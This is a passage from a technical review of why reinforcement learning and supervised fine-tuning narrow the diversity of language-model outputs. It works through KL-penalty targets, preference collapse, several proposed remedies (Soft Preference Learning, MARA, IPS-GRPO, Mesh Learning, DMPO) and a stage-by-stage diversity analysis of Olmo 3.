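*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes collapse to the mode-seeking nature of reverse KL, and uses groups of sampled answers to approximate a forward KL to a reward-based target. If a policy could match its target perfectly, it would end up the same under either direction of KL. But *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that language models cannot represent some targets, which is one reason trained models can be narrower than their targets.

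### Rewards learned from preferences

The usual assumption in RLHF, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that if a share p of people prefer y₁ to y₂, the difference in reward is log[p/(1 − p)]. Inserting this into the ratio formula gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂)] × [p/(1 − p)]^(1/β)

Suppose 70% of people prefer one of two suggestions, and the reference model makes both equally often. With β = 0.1, the target policy favors the preferred suggestion by (7/3)^10, or about 4,800 to 1. With β = 0.01, even a 51% majority leads to odds of about 55 to 1. This applies to both RLHF and DPO because they have the same target policy.

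*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that developers typically choose β between 0.01 and 0.1. In its example, when β = 0.1, an answer preferred by 80% of people makes up 99.9999% of the outputs. Slocum and colleagues point out that the same arithmetic applies to trivial preferences, so if slightly more people like one of two synonyms, the best policy uses it nearly every time.

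Whether this is a fault depends on why people disagree. If labellers are trying to judge the same thing and sometimes make mistakes, favouring the majority corrects their errors. Slocum and colleagues note that labellers disagree on 37% of the comparisons in the dataset they used for chat, and that much of this disagreement may be noise.

Always giving the majority's answer can be reasonable even when people have different tastes. If 70% of users prefer the museum and 30% the park, always suggesting the museum gives a random user their favourite 70% of the time. A policy that matched the 70–30 split would do so only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). But collapse hurts the minority, who never get their favourite, and anyone who asks for several suggestions.

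### Preference collapse

In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) say "preference collapse" occurs when a policy virtually ignores minority preferences. They say a small β or a lopsided reference model can cause it. A lopsided reference model can also work against the majority. Suppose 70% of people prefer an answer that the reference model gives 1% of the time, and the only alternative gets the other 99%. With β = 1, the target gives the preferred answer only 2.3% of the time, because a large β preserves the reference model's bias. Reducing β to 0.1 raises this to 98%, well above the 70% who prefer that answer, because a small β exaggerates the majority preference.

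Xiao and colleagues sampled two responses to each prompt from two reference models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, and compared the responses' probabilities. In most pairs, one response had almost all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. The researchers suspect that differences in length cause this imbalance, since the probability of a text shrinks with every token. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 50-token response is about 10¹⁵ times as likely as a 100-token one.

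This comparison is weak evidence about meaning. Both responses could recommend a museum, and a long answer that is improbable as a string may still have a meaning the model expresses often.

To fix this, they propose a regulariser that makes the policy match the reward model's preferences exactly, and they prove that it must be −log π(y), apart from terms that do not affect the result. Averaged over outputs, this is an entropy bonus with a weight of exactly 1 and no reference model. OPT-1.3B trained this way produced nonsense, as expected from the arithmetic of entropy bonuses. Its perplexity rose to 2,344, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF.

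They then restricted the entropy term to responses that are sufficiently likely under the reference model and used a KL penalty for the rest. They measured success by the divergence between the policy's preferences and the reward model's over pairs of responses. It fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

In the Llama comparison, matching improved but reported entropy fell from 1.05 to 0.79. Xiao and colleagues attribute the drop to the policy concentrating on likely responses. However, the average response grew from 108 tokens to 254. If the entropy figures are averages per token, as their size suggests, the entropy of a whole response rose from about 113 nats to 201. Neither per-token nor whole-response entropy shows whether the responses expressed more meanings.

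### Separating entropy from cross-entropy

Because a KL penalty combines an entropy bonus with a reward for writing what the reference model finds likely, a developer who raises β to get more variety also ties the policy more closely to the reference model. Slocum and colleagues give the two parts separate weights in a method they call Soft Preference Learning:

maximise E[r(y)] + α H(π) + β E[log π₀(y)]

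The last term is the negative of the cross-entropy between the policy and the reference model. The target distribution becomes

π*(y) = π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α) / Z

Setting α equal to β gives the ordinary KL penalty. If the reference model gives two outputs equal probability, α = 1 makes the target match the population's preferences, so an output that 80% of people prefer appears 80% of the time.

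The new target is the old one with every probability raised to the power β/α and rescaled. This is like raising the sampling temperature to α/β, but it applies to whole outputs, so their order from most to least likely stays the same. Ordinary temperature scaling flattens each token's distribution separately, which can change that order and lets errors build up over a long text.

In the free-afternoon example with β = 0.05, doubling the entropy weight to α = 0.1 raises the effective number of meanings from 1.7 to 2.8, provided each meaning has the same number of equally likely phrasings. Otherwise, the method partly brings back an entropy bonus's tendency to favor meanings with more phrasings. If a meaning has N equally likely phrasings, flattening the distribution over outputs multiplies its weight by N^(1 − β/α), which is √N when α is twice β. Suppose two meanings have equal rewards and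 equal reference probabilities, but one has 10 phrasings and the other has 1,000. Soft Preference Learning then favors the meaning with 1,000 phrasings by 10 to 1, whereas an ordinary KL penalty gives even odds.

In experiments, the method did improve some measures of diversity in content. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on chat preferences with β = 0.1 and sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts. They measured diversity by embedding distance and by a language model's ratings of logical disagreement and of variety in content, and compared each of these three measures with three measures of quality. In all nine combinations, their method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a higher token temperature, and in six it beat every sampling method they tried. At the highest settings, the ratings for variety in content fell.

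Models had up to 128 attempts at each mathematics problem. Ordinary DPO did best on easy and medium problems. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning solved 10% more than DPO when both had 128 attempts, and it matched DPO's result with only 84. This is consistent with the idea that varied approaches help on hard problems, though the evaluation counted correct answers and not methods.

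In the multiple-choice tests, the model answers with a single letter, so wording isn't a problem. After DPO, the model's probabilities predicted its accuracy less well than they had before preference training. With α slightly above β, they predicted accuracy better than the original model's did, and accuracy was similar to or slightly higher than with DPO.

*Quality-constrained Entropy Maximization Policy Optimization for LLM Diversity* (2026) maximises entropy alone, subject to a constraint on quality. This still rewards variety over outputs, so a new phrasing that meets the constraint counts the same as a new meaning.

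### Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation

GX-Chen and colleagues propose to change the reward so that the target becomes even across good outputs. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), has a threshold τ above which an output counts as good. Among the good outputs in a batch, the software picks the one that the reference model finds most likely, called the anchor z. Rewards below the threshold stay the same, and every good output gets

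new reward = r(z) + β [log π₀(z) − log π₀(y)]

Rarer outputs receive a larger addition to their reward, which exactly cancels their lower reference probability. Inserting the new reward into the formula for the target gives every good output the same weight, π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β).

Suppose a model must answer the free-afternoon question with a single letter, with β = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.70. All four suggestions count as good, and A is the anchor.

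| Suggestion | Reference probability | Original reward | New reward | Target before | Target after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.80 | 0.800 | 84% | 25% |
| B | 25% | 0.75 | 0.844 | 13% | 25% |
| C | 10% | 0.70 | 0.890 | 1.9% | 25% |
| D | 5% | 0.70 | 0.924 | 0.9% | 25% |

The effective number of meanings rises from 1.7 to 4. The changes in reward are modest because a small β also makes the target sensitive to small differences in reward. The method does not distinguish between levels of quality above the threshold τ, so the choice of τ determines how much reward a developer gives up for variety.

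The even split over meanings depends on each suggestion having one phrasing. MARA gives all good outputs equal probability, so a meaning's share of that probability is proportional to its number of good phrasings, as under an entropy bonus. If the museum has 1,000 good phrasings and calling a friend has 10, the museum gets 99% of the probability. If the reference model expressed those two meanings equally often and both had the same reward, the ordinary KL penalty would keep them even, while MARA would cause a collapse onto the museum.

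GX-Chen and colleagues first tested MARA on a task where wording hardly matters. They asked Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer, either 1 or 2, and gave a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. With ordinary KL penalties of various strengths, all but one run ended up producing only one of the two numbers. With MARA, many runs produced both numbers almost equally often, still in the correct format.

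The runs without MARA usually, but not always, settled on 1, which was the more likely answer under the original model. With equal rewards, the target never gives the less likely answer a higher probability, so the training process must have caused any run to settle on 2.

They then trained Qwen3-1.7B on open-ended chat prompts and sampled ten answers to each of the *NoveltyBench* prompts. In the table, RLOO is the algorithm they based their version of MARA on. "Quality" is the score from a reward model they did not use in training, and "distinct answers" is the number of groups the *NoveltyBench* classifier found.

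| Model | Quality | Variety of n-grams | Embedding distance | Distinct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA raised quality and the variety of n-grams, but it did not raise embedding distance above the baselines. The number of distinct answers has a standard error of about 0.25, so there is some evidence of more meanings only for the forward-KL version. One would expect these results from a method that rewards rare outputs without checking whether their meaning is new.

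The chemistry experiments are similar. A model wrote molecules as strings of text and was rewarded for predicted binding to a protein, resemblance to known drugs and ease of synthesis. Each run was limited to evaluating 10,000 molecules. On one version of the task, adding MARA to the established method REINVENT raised the average number of unique high-reward molecules from 6,569 to 6,834. But the number of structurally well-separated molecules fell from 67 to 59, so the extra molecules did not widen the range of structures.

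The gain in unique molecules also depended on a REINVENT setting called σ. MARA found more unique molecules in all four comparisons at σ = 128, the value used in the main results, but fewer in three of the four at σ = 256.

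## Why trained models narrow further than the best policy would

If every correct answer earns the same reward, the best policy under a KL penalty produces the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model. Trained models often don't. In almost all of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model settled on just one of two equally rewarded numbers. The cause must lie in what the model can represent or in how training changes it.

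### The target under a pass/fail reward

Suppose a checker gives correct outputs a reward of 1 and incorrect outputs 0, and the reference model is correct with probability A. The target distribution is then correct with probability

A e^(1/β) / (1 − A + A e^(1/β))

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* calculates that if A is 10%, the target is correct 90% of the time at β = 0.23. At β = 0.1, the formula gives 99.96%. With the smaller values common in practice, the target is almost exactly the reference model with its incorrect outputs removed. The paper calls this the filtered model and shows that, of all policies that are always correct, it has the smallest KL divergence from the reference model.

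However, a small β makes the preference for the filtered model very weak. Collapsing onto one output that has 1% probability under the filtered model adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, to the divergence. At β = 0.001, this increases the penalty by only 0.0046, so the collapsed policy scores better than a varied one if it is correct even half a percentage point more often.

### A model that cannot represent the target

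The filtered model is hard to reproduce one token at a time. For every possible next token, a policy would have to estimate the chance that an output continuing from there ends up correct, multiply it by the token's reference probability, and then rescale the results. A policy that always writes one memorised answer doesn't need to estimate these chances.

The paper uses an example with five outputs, three of them correct, to show which policies score higher under the objective when the filtered model cannot be reached. It compares several fixed policies, including these two.

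| Output | Correct? | Reference model | Filtered model | Broad policy | Narrow policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 10% | 20% | 18.6% | 5% |
| 2 | Yes | 22% | 44% | 40.9% | 5% |
| 3 | Yes | 18% | 36% | 33.5% | 88% |
| 4 | No | 25% | 0% | 2.8% | 1% |
| 5 | No | 25% | 0% | 4.2% | 1% |

The broad policy is correct 93% of the time and has 2.9 effective correct outputs, the same as the filtered model. The narrow policy is correct 98% of the time and has 1.5. The broad policy diverges from the reference model by 0.44 nats and the narrow one by 1.22 nats, so the narrow policy scores higher on the objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

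To test whether training moves this way, the paper uses a tiny model that writes three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. An output is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 sequences correct. The policy must choose the last token from the middle one alone, without seeing the first. Training put 97% of the probability on 000, 111 and 222 at β = 0.2, and 97% on 000 alone at β = 0.1. The filtered model would give about half its probability to the six correct sequences other than 000, 111 and 222.

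The paper attributes this collapse to the handicap, which explains only part of it. Under this restriction, a policy that is always correct can produce at most three sequences, because the middle token must determine the other two. But it could produce 000, 111 and 222 with perfect accuracy and a smaller KL divergence than 000 alone. The final collapse onto 000 is therefore not the best result for the restricted model at any β, so training must have got stuck at a worse policy.

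In the same paper, a version without the handicap, which could represent the filtered model exactly, also collapsed at small β. Starting training from a solution found at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests that the order of training matters as well as the final objective.

### Common answers receive larger updates

One reason training gets stuck is that it changes common outputs faster than rare ones. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a policy that chooses directly among a few outcomes. It gives each outcome a score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities with a softmax. If training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, the odds of outcome i over outcome j change at the rate

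d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Here a is the advantage, an outcome's reward minus the policy's current average reward. Each advantage is multiplied by the outcome's own probability, so when two correct answers have the same advantage, the more common one increases its lead.

In the free-afternoon example, suppose a checker accepts cooking (C) and calling a friend (D) and rejects the other two suggestions. The equations have an exact solution when training starts from the reference model and uses reward alone.

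| | P(C) | P(D) | Odds of C over D | Effective number of accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 10% | 5% | 2 to 1 | 1.9 |
| When 86% of outputs are accepted | 78.5% | 7.1% | 11 to 1 | 1.3 |
| When 99% of outputs are accepted | 97.6% | 1.4% | 68 to 1 | 1.1 |
| Target with a small KL penalty | 67% | 33% | 2 to 1 | 1.9 |

Nothing in the reward favours C over D. C wins because the reference model suggested it twice as often.

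Entropy and KL terms only oppose this pressure and don't remove it, as Sinha and colleagues argue, but that does not make collapse inevitable. A KL penalty pulls the odds back towards 2 to 1, and the push from the reward fades as errors disappear. The pull would eventually outweigh the push, though this may take far longer than anyone trains. In the third row of the table, a penalty with β = 0.001 pulls about 60 times more weakly than the reward pushes.

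The result also depends on the update rule. If each logit changed by its advantage alone, without being multiplied by the answer's probability, the log-odds would change at the rate rᵢ − rⱼ. A constant reward gap would then make the odds grow exponentially, but the odds between two equally rewarded answers would stay the same. The paper's abstract describes this exponential growth, while its theorem proves the growth that occurs when the probability factor is included. Real language models follow neither rule exactly, because each update to their shared parameters changes the probabilities of many outputs at once.

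The same equations give the rate at which entropy changes:

dH/dt = −Cov(log p, p × a)

When the policy's most likely outputs also receive the strongest reinforcement, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the example, entropy rises at first because the accepted suggestions are rare, then falls once they dominate. A similar relation holds for a language model's next-token distribution in a fixed context. Cui and colleagues (2025) used this covariance to explain why entropy falls during reasoning training. *Beyond Mode Collapse* lists their remedy, which limits updates on high-covariance tokens. Like an entropy bonus, this remedy acts on tokens and does not distinguish wording from meaning.

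### Collapse after the errors have gone

Diversity can keep falling even when every output is correct. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* trained a one-layer transformer to find paths through a random network of 100 nodes. Given a start and a destination, the model wrote a sequence of nodes and earned a reward of 1 if the sequence was a valid path. The paper measured diversity by counting the different correct paths in 100 samples.

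Without a KL penalty, the model reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but its outputs kept losing diversity until it gave only one path for each pair. As diversity disappeared, further training also lowered accuracy on pairs outside the training set.

Sampling noise causes the narrowing at this stage. When all outputs earn the same reward, the average gradient is zero, but each update still reinforces whichever path the model sampled. The resulting random changes to the log-odds cancel on average, but over time the log-odds still wander further from their starting point. When they become large in either direction, one path has nearly all the probability.

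The paper proves that the policy's divergence from an even choice among valid next steps never falls on average. The proof assumes that the model's choice depends only on the current node and the destination, and that invalid steps already have zero probability. GRPO differs in that it makes no update when all the sampled answers are correct, but noise can still shift the odds while some attempts fail. This may be how a few of GX-Chen and colleagues' runs settled on the number that the original model produced less often.

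Adding a KL penalty kept diversity high in the planning task. Stronger penalties preserved more paths but lowered training accuracy. A penalty may not restore diversity that training has already removed. In the paper's analysis, a step with zero probability can stay at zero even with the penalty, because the model never samples it.

Q-learning, another algorithm in the same study, avoided the trade-off when it received a reward for reaching the destination and a penalty for every invalid move. It estimates the value of each next step instead of reinforcing the steps it samples. All valid next steps converged to the same value, so the policy could be both accurate and varied. Q-learning failed almost entirely when the only reward was for the complete path, and checks on each individual step are rarely available for free text.

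### Dividing the reward by the outcome's probability

Sinha and colleagues propose to cancel the advantage of common outcomes by dividing each outcome's reward by its probability. The average of r/p over the policy's outputs is just the sum of all rewards, which no policy can change, so the method treats p as a constant when it computes the gradient. What remains is

Σ r(i) ∇ log pᵢ

This gradient leads to a policy that produces each outcome in proportion to its reward. If C and D each earn 1 and the others earn 0, the policy produces C and D equally often, regardless of how often the reference model produced them.

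IPS-GRPO, the version for language models, samples a group of answers and estimates p as the share with the same outcome. It sets a minimum for this share to prevent extreme weights. Someone has to define which answers count as the same outcome, so the method needs a meaning partition.

Sinha and colleagues illustrate the problem with a grid that has two equally rewarded destinations. The agent can reach the first by 35 paths and the second by 7. A policy that chose evenly among all 42 paths would reach the first 83% of the time. A policy trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus ended up reaching it nearly 100% of the time, although it had found both destinations early in training. A policy trained using IPS-GRPO, also with an entropy bonus, kept reaching both destinations but used only a few of the paths to each.

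They also tested the method on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have several valid answers, all of them known. All the methods used a KL penalty. The table shows the share of valid answers that each trained model recovered.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

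These gains are large, and extra wording can't inflate them because the outcomes are formal objects. The result for causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and minimum share, but even the worst combination recovered 17.6%, slightly above GRPO. In a chemistry task, replacing the learning algorithm in REINVENT with IPS-GRPO raised the number of unique high-reward molecules from 5,695 to 7,371, though this count does not show how different their structures were.

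Sampling in proportion to reward is not always desirable. Suppose two correct answers each get a reward of 1, and 100 wrong answers each get 0.1 for using the right format. A policy that sampled in proportion to these rewards would be wrong 83% of the time. The method also works only when outcomes recur within a group. If every sampled essay counts as a different outcome, all of them get the same weight and the correction has no effect.

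### Strategies that training reinforces together

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* studies collapse at the level of solution strategies, which it defines without reference to meaning. For each solution, the researchers take the gradient of its log probability with respect to the model's parameters. The dot product of two solutions' gradients measures how much reinforcing one would raise the log probability of the other. Two solutions belong to the same strategy if they reinforce each other and have nearly the same effects on the other solutions examined. The definition requires them to have exactly the same set of close matches, so that each solution belongs to exactly one strategy.

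These groups have some connection to meaning. A language model sorted correct solutions to school mathematics problems by method. Solutions that used the same method reinforced each other much more than solutions that used different methods.

The paper's first theorem states that GRPO and two of its variants, DAPO and GSPO, will probably concentrate nearly all probability on one strategy per question. The proof requires:

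- a tiny learning rate, with its inverse much larger than the response length in tokens but much smaller than the cube of that length
- a large training set drawn from the same distribution as the test set
- accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1
- strategies that all differ in how strongly training favours them

The last condition is crucial because, even when a checker rewards two methods equally, updates from other questions also affect how likely the model is to use each one. Those updates make a method that works on many problems more likely, while a correct but specialised one may become less likely. The paper combines these influences into an "effective reward" for each method.

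A further theorem gives, for each fixed penalty, the gap in effective reward (as a multiple of β) beyond which the penalty fails to prevent collapse. If the most favoured strategy has a 25% share under the reference model, the theorem guarantees that its share will reach 99% once the gap exceeds 5.7β with reverse KL, 69β with the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence or 75β with forward KL. The theorem covers only a limited period of training, during which the effective rewards stay roughly constant. The result that a KL penalty preserves the odds between equally rewarded answers still holds, because it concerns the best policy for the checker's reward rather than the direction in which training moves.

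In the experiments, accuracy itself eventually crashed on problems from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics competition, with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO. Adding a KL or JS penalty to GRPO did not prevent the crash. A warning signal based on how closely the gradients of sampled responses align rose beforehand.

The paper's explanation for the crash is less convincing. It proves that high accuracy requires a minimum number of strategies, but it counts them across the whole test set, so one good strategy per question could be enough. The planning model, for example, kept perfect training accuracy with one path per pair. The proof also assumes that the policy's probabilities barely change during a period when, according to the first theorem, nearly all the probability moves to one strategy.

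### Balancing the growth of strategies

In Mesh Learning, the paper's remedy, a larger language model suggests four methods for each problem before training, and the policy attempts the problem with each of them. A regulariser then compares how much the log probability of correct solutions has risen for each method since the start of training. It holds back the methods with the largest rises and strengthens those with the smallest.

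If the probabilities of all methods grew equally by this measure, their ratios would stay the same as in the reference model. The regulariser therefore directly encourages the ratios that the KL target has when rewards are equal. Unlike an ordinary KL penalty, it doesn't penalise raising the probability of all correct methods together.

| Training method, Qwen3-4B | AIME 2026 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
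| GRPO | 43.3% | 81.6% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 43.3% | 82.2% |
| GRPO with JS penalty | 40.0% | 81.8% |
| GRPO with suggested methods only | 43.3% | 81.6% |
| Mesh Learning | 56.7% | 86.8% |

Adding only the suggestions to GRPO made no difference, so the balancing appears to matter. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so the gain of 13.4 percentage points is about four problems. The gain grew with more attempts, reaching 32.6 points at pass@128.

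In one case study, a model kept two solution methods after Mesh Learning but lost nearly all its variety of wording. It solved a problem about a geometric sequence by one method in three of ten attempts and by another in the other seven, and solutions that used the same method were almost word-for-word the same. The two methods were similar, however. Both found the common ratio and used the same formula for the eighth term, but one cancelled powers while the other multiplied out the numbers before simplifying.

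### Is reverse KL to blame?

*Beyond Mode Collapse* instead argues that GRPO implicitly minimises the reverse KL divergence to a distribution concentrated on the highest-reward output, and that this makes the policy settle on the first good solution it finds. But if several outputs tie for the highest reward, that distribution is spread evenly over all of them, so a policy that matched it would produce varied outputs.

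Both directions of KL lead to the same target, but the direction can change the speed of training. Suppose the target is two thirds C and one third D, but the policy has fallen to 0.1% D. The gradient of forward KL raises the logit of D at a rate of 0.33, the difference between its target and current probabilities. With reverse KL, the correction is multiplied by the policy's probability of D, so the rate is only 0.006 and D starts to recover about 50 times more slowly. The inverse-probability method has the same advantage as forward KL because its gradient is that of a forward KL to the reward-proportional distribution.

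FlowRL provides some evidence for this account. It trains towards a varied target based on reward, but does so by minimising reverse KL. In one of Sinha and colleagues' experiments, the reward had four equally good peaks, and both FlowRL and GRPO put most of their probability on a single peak, while IPS-GRPO covered all four. Since FlowRL's target was varied, its narrowing must have come from training.

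*Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes DMPO, a method that samples a group of outputs and gives each a target share that rises with its reward. It adds a loss for the squared difference between these shares and the policy's shares within the group. On hard optimisation problems, such as finding short routes, DMPO scored 43.9% on a measure of solution quality, compared with 40.1% for GRPO. On versions with images, the scores were 43.1% and 38.4%. Better solutions are consistent with wider exploration, but these scores do not measure how many different solutions the model can find.

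DMPO's loss also only weakly constrains the actual probabilities. DMPO computes the policy's shares from the average log probability per token, to avoid a bias against long outputs. Suppose two 500-token solutions have averages of −0.2 and −0.4. Their shares are 55% and 45%, which is close to even, although the first solution is about 10⁴³ times as likely as the second. The target also gives a museum seven eighths of the group's probability if seven of eight equally rewarded samples recommend it.

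Direct comparisons of divergences give conflicting results. *The Choice of Divergence* found that forward KL and JS penalties improved both pass@1 and pass@k, but in *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, a JS penalty did not prevent the accuracy crash. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* describes work in which Kruszewski and colleagues trained models towards the filtered model with a range of divergences. The divergences closer to forward KL gave more coverage but less precision.

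That trade-off can be severe when a model can't represent its target. In the three-token model, the restricted policy closest to the filtered model in forward KL was correct about 39% of the time, barely better than the reference model's 35%.

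## Where diversity is lost in post-training

Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. It starts with supervised fine-tuning, followed by preference training, reinforcement learning or both. Entropy and KL terms normally apply only after supervised fine-tuning, so they cannot prevent earlier losses of diversity.

### An early dispute about RLHF

The idea that RLHF makes models repetitive spread through internet forums before anyone tested it carefully. In 2022 a pseudonymous writer, janus, reported that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 strongly favoured one number when asked for a random one, and suspected RLHF was the cause. OpenAI later disclosed that it had fine-tuned this model on highly rated samples, without reinforcement learning. Other researchers tried the same prompt on text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find such a strong preference.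 Over several prompts, they found no consistent difference in next-token entropy between the base, supervised and RLHF models. They argued that RLHF might even be safer, because its KL penalty keeps a model near its starting point and supervised fine-tuning usually has no such penalty.

Critics replied that next-token entropy was the wrong thing to measure. A model whose wording varies widely could still end every story with a wedding party, which would give it high next-token entropy but low semantic entropy.

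In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) used supervised learning to fine-tune the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarise Reddit posts. They then trained this model further using PPO with a KL penalty of β = 0.05, keeping the fine-tuned model as the reference. They sampled 16 summaries from each model for each of 500 posts and compared them by distinct n-grams, by embedding distance, and by how often their sentences contradicted or implied each other.

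For a single post, the RLHF model's summaries were much less diverse in n-grams and embeddings than the supervised model's, but there was no meaningful difference on the contradiction measure. Kirk and colleagues also measured diversity across prompts by taking one summary of each post and scoring the whole set. The RLHF model was again less diverse, but by a much smaller margin. Best-of-16 sampling with the same reward model roughly matched or exceeded the supervised model's diversity across prompts in n-grams and embeddings. So the reward model alone does not explain the loss across prompts, and PPO training must have contributed.

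The researchers saw no meaningful differences in initial tests on models trained to follow instructions. They suspected that their measures, which suit outputs of about a sentence, might be the reason, and noted that RLHF models also write longer responses.

Kirk and colleagues then varied the KL penalty, training summarisation models with β = 0.01, 0.05, 0.5 and 1. Higher penalties led to less diversity and generally to worse summaries. As β grows, the target distribution approaches the reference model, which was more diverse, so the target distribution does not explain the result. The cause probably lies in training, but Kirk and colleagues did not identify it. PPO may have responded more strongly to the part of the penalty that rewards text that is likely under the reference model than to the part that rewards entropy.

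*Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separates the diversity of token predictions from the diversity of finished outputs, which participants in the forum dispute had mixed up. It reports that supervised fine-tuning and reward-based training affect the two differently.

### The loss at each stage in Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues traced the loss of diversity through Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) after every stage of training. They tested 13 checkpoints, each with about 7 billion parameters, on 15 tasks, including summaries, mathematics, code, stories and contested topics. They drew 16 outputs for each prompt and removed any chain of thought, so the results cover only final responses.

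All the checkpoints descend from one base model:

- The three Think models come from supervised fine-tuning, DPO and RLVR, in that order. The supervised stage used about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1.
- The three Instruct models went through the same stages with different data. Their supervised examples came from a wider range of sources and had no written reasoning.
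- The six RL-Zero models skipped supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The table shows how mean embedding distance changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's value, averaged over the tasks.

| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
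| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Supervised fine-tuning accounted for nearly all of the diversity lost in the Think line and more than half of that lost in the Instruct line. In the Think line, the drop in diversity at this stage ranged from 45% on a test of following precise instructions to 80% on one summarisation task.

The Instruct figure includes a partial recovery. Instruct's supervised stage started from the Think model that had already lost 62% of its diversity, and training on broader data restored about two fifths of that loss. DPO then removed much more diversity from the Instruct line than from the Think line, which had less left.

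Karouzos and colleagues attribute the Think line's steep loss of diversity to its training data, because two related teacher models write similar responses and the model learns to imitate them. This explanation is plausible, but the Think and Instruct lines also had different starting points, and the study covers only one family of models at one size.

### Does supervised fine-tuning always narrow a model?

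*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) provides separate evidence that the data matter. The researchers measure diversity by the collision probability, which is the chance that two independent responses to one prompt are the same. A softer version uses the average similarity of the two responses. Under the reference model, the free-afternoon suggestions have a collision probability of 0.60² + 0.25² + 0.10² + 0.05² = 0.435.

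One study fine-tuned four small models on people's answers to three large social surveys. Before this training, three of the four models repeated themselves more than people did, with median collision probabilities 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level. With enough survey data, all four came close to the human level. The study also trained the models on human solutions to programming problems, which moved both the models that had been too repetitive and those that had been too varied towards the human level.

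Their theorem explains why this should happen. The gap in collision probability between the model and its training distribution cannot exceed

√KL(data‖model)

Supervised fine-tuning reduces this divergence. At 0.01 nats, a model imitating the free-afternoon distribution must have a collision probability between 0.335 and 0.535. The theorem also applies if two responses count as the same whenever they share a meaning. It gives no information once the divergence reaches 1 nat, and the divergence can easily exceed that for long responses.

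A model that imitates its data well therefore becomes about as varied as the data. Its outputs can become more varied if it trains on varied human answers, or less varied if it trains on millions of examples from two teacher models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes using annotations to reduce the loss of diversity.

### More varied words, more similar stories

Karouzos and colleagues compared the base model with the final Think model on a story-writing task. Lexical diversity, based on distinct n-grams, rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while mean embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.6 effective stories among the 16 samples.

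A developer who tracked only vocabulary would have concluded that post-training made the stories far more diverse. The contrast may be somewhat exaggerated, because base models often repeat phrases within a single text, which lowers the n-gram score, and incoherent stories can be far apart in embedding space. A language model judge preferred the Think model's stories to the base model's 97% of the time, so quality changed along with diversity. The contradiction measure barely fell, from 1.16 to 1.12, which suggests that the stories still differed in their specific events.

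The RL-Zero models were about as diverse as the base model on this task, but the judge preferred their stories only about half the time. They had not been rewarded for writing good stories.

### What a KL penalty preserves after the loss

The reference model is normally the supervised fine-tuned model, so a KL penalty protects the diversity left after fine-tuning and discourages the policy from recovering the diversity that fine-tuning removed.

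For example, suppose supervised fine-tuning changes the free-afternoon probabilities as follows.

| Suggestion | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| A, museum | 60% | 96% |
| B, park | 25% | 3% |
| C, cooking | 10% | 0.9% |
| D, calling a friend | 5% | 0.1% |
| Effective number of meanings | 2.8 | 1.2 |

If the fine-tuned model becomes the reference, returning to the original mix requires a divergence of at least 0.68 nats, while collapsing completely onto the museum requires only log(1/0.96), or 0.04 nats. The penalty is therefore about 17 times larger for restoring the lost meanings than for losing the remaining ones. With equal rewards, the best policy keeps the museum's share at 96% for any β.

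Developers could use the pretrained model as the reference instead. But the penalty would then also apply to useful changes from supervised fine-tuning, such as learning to follow instructions and write coherent answers.

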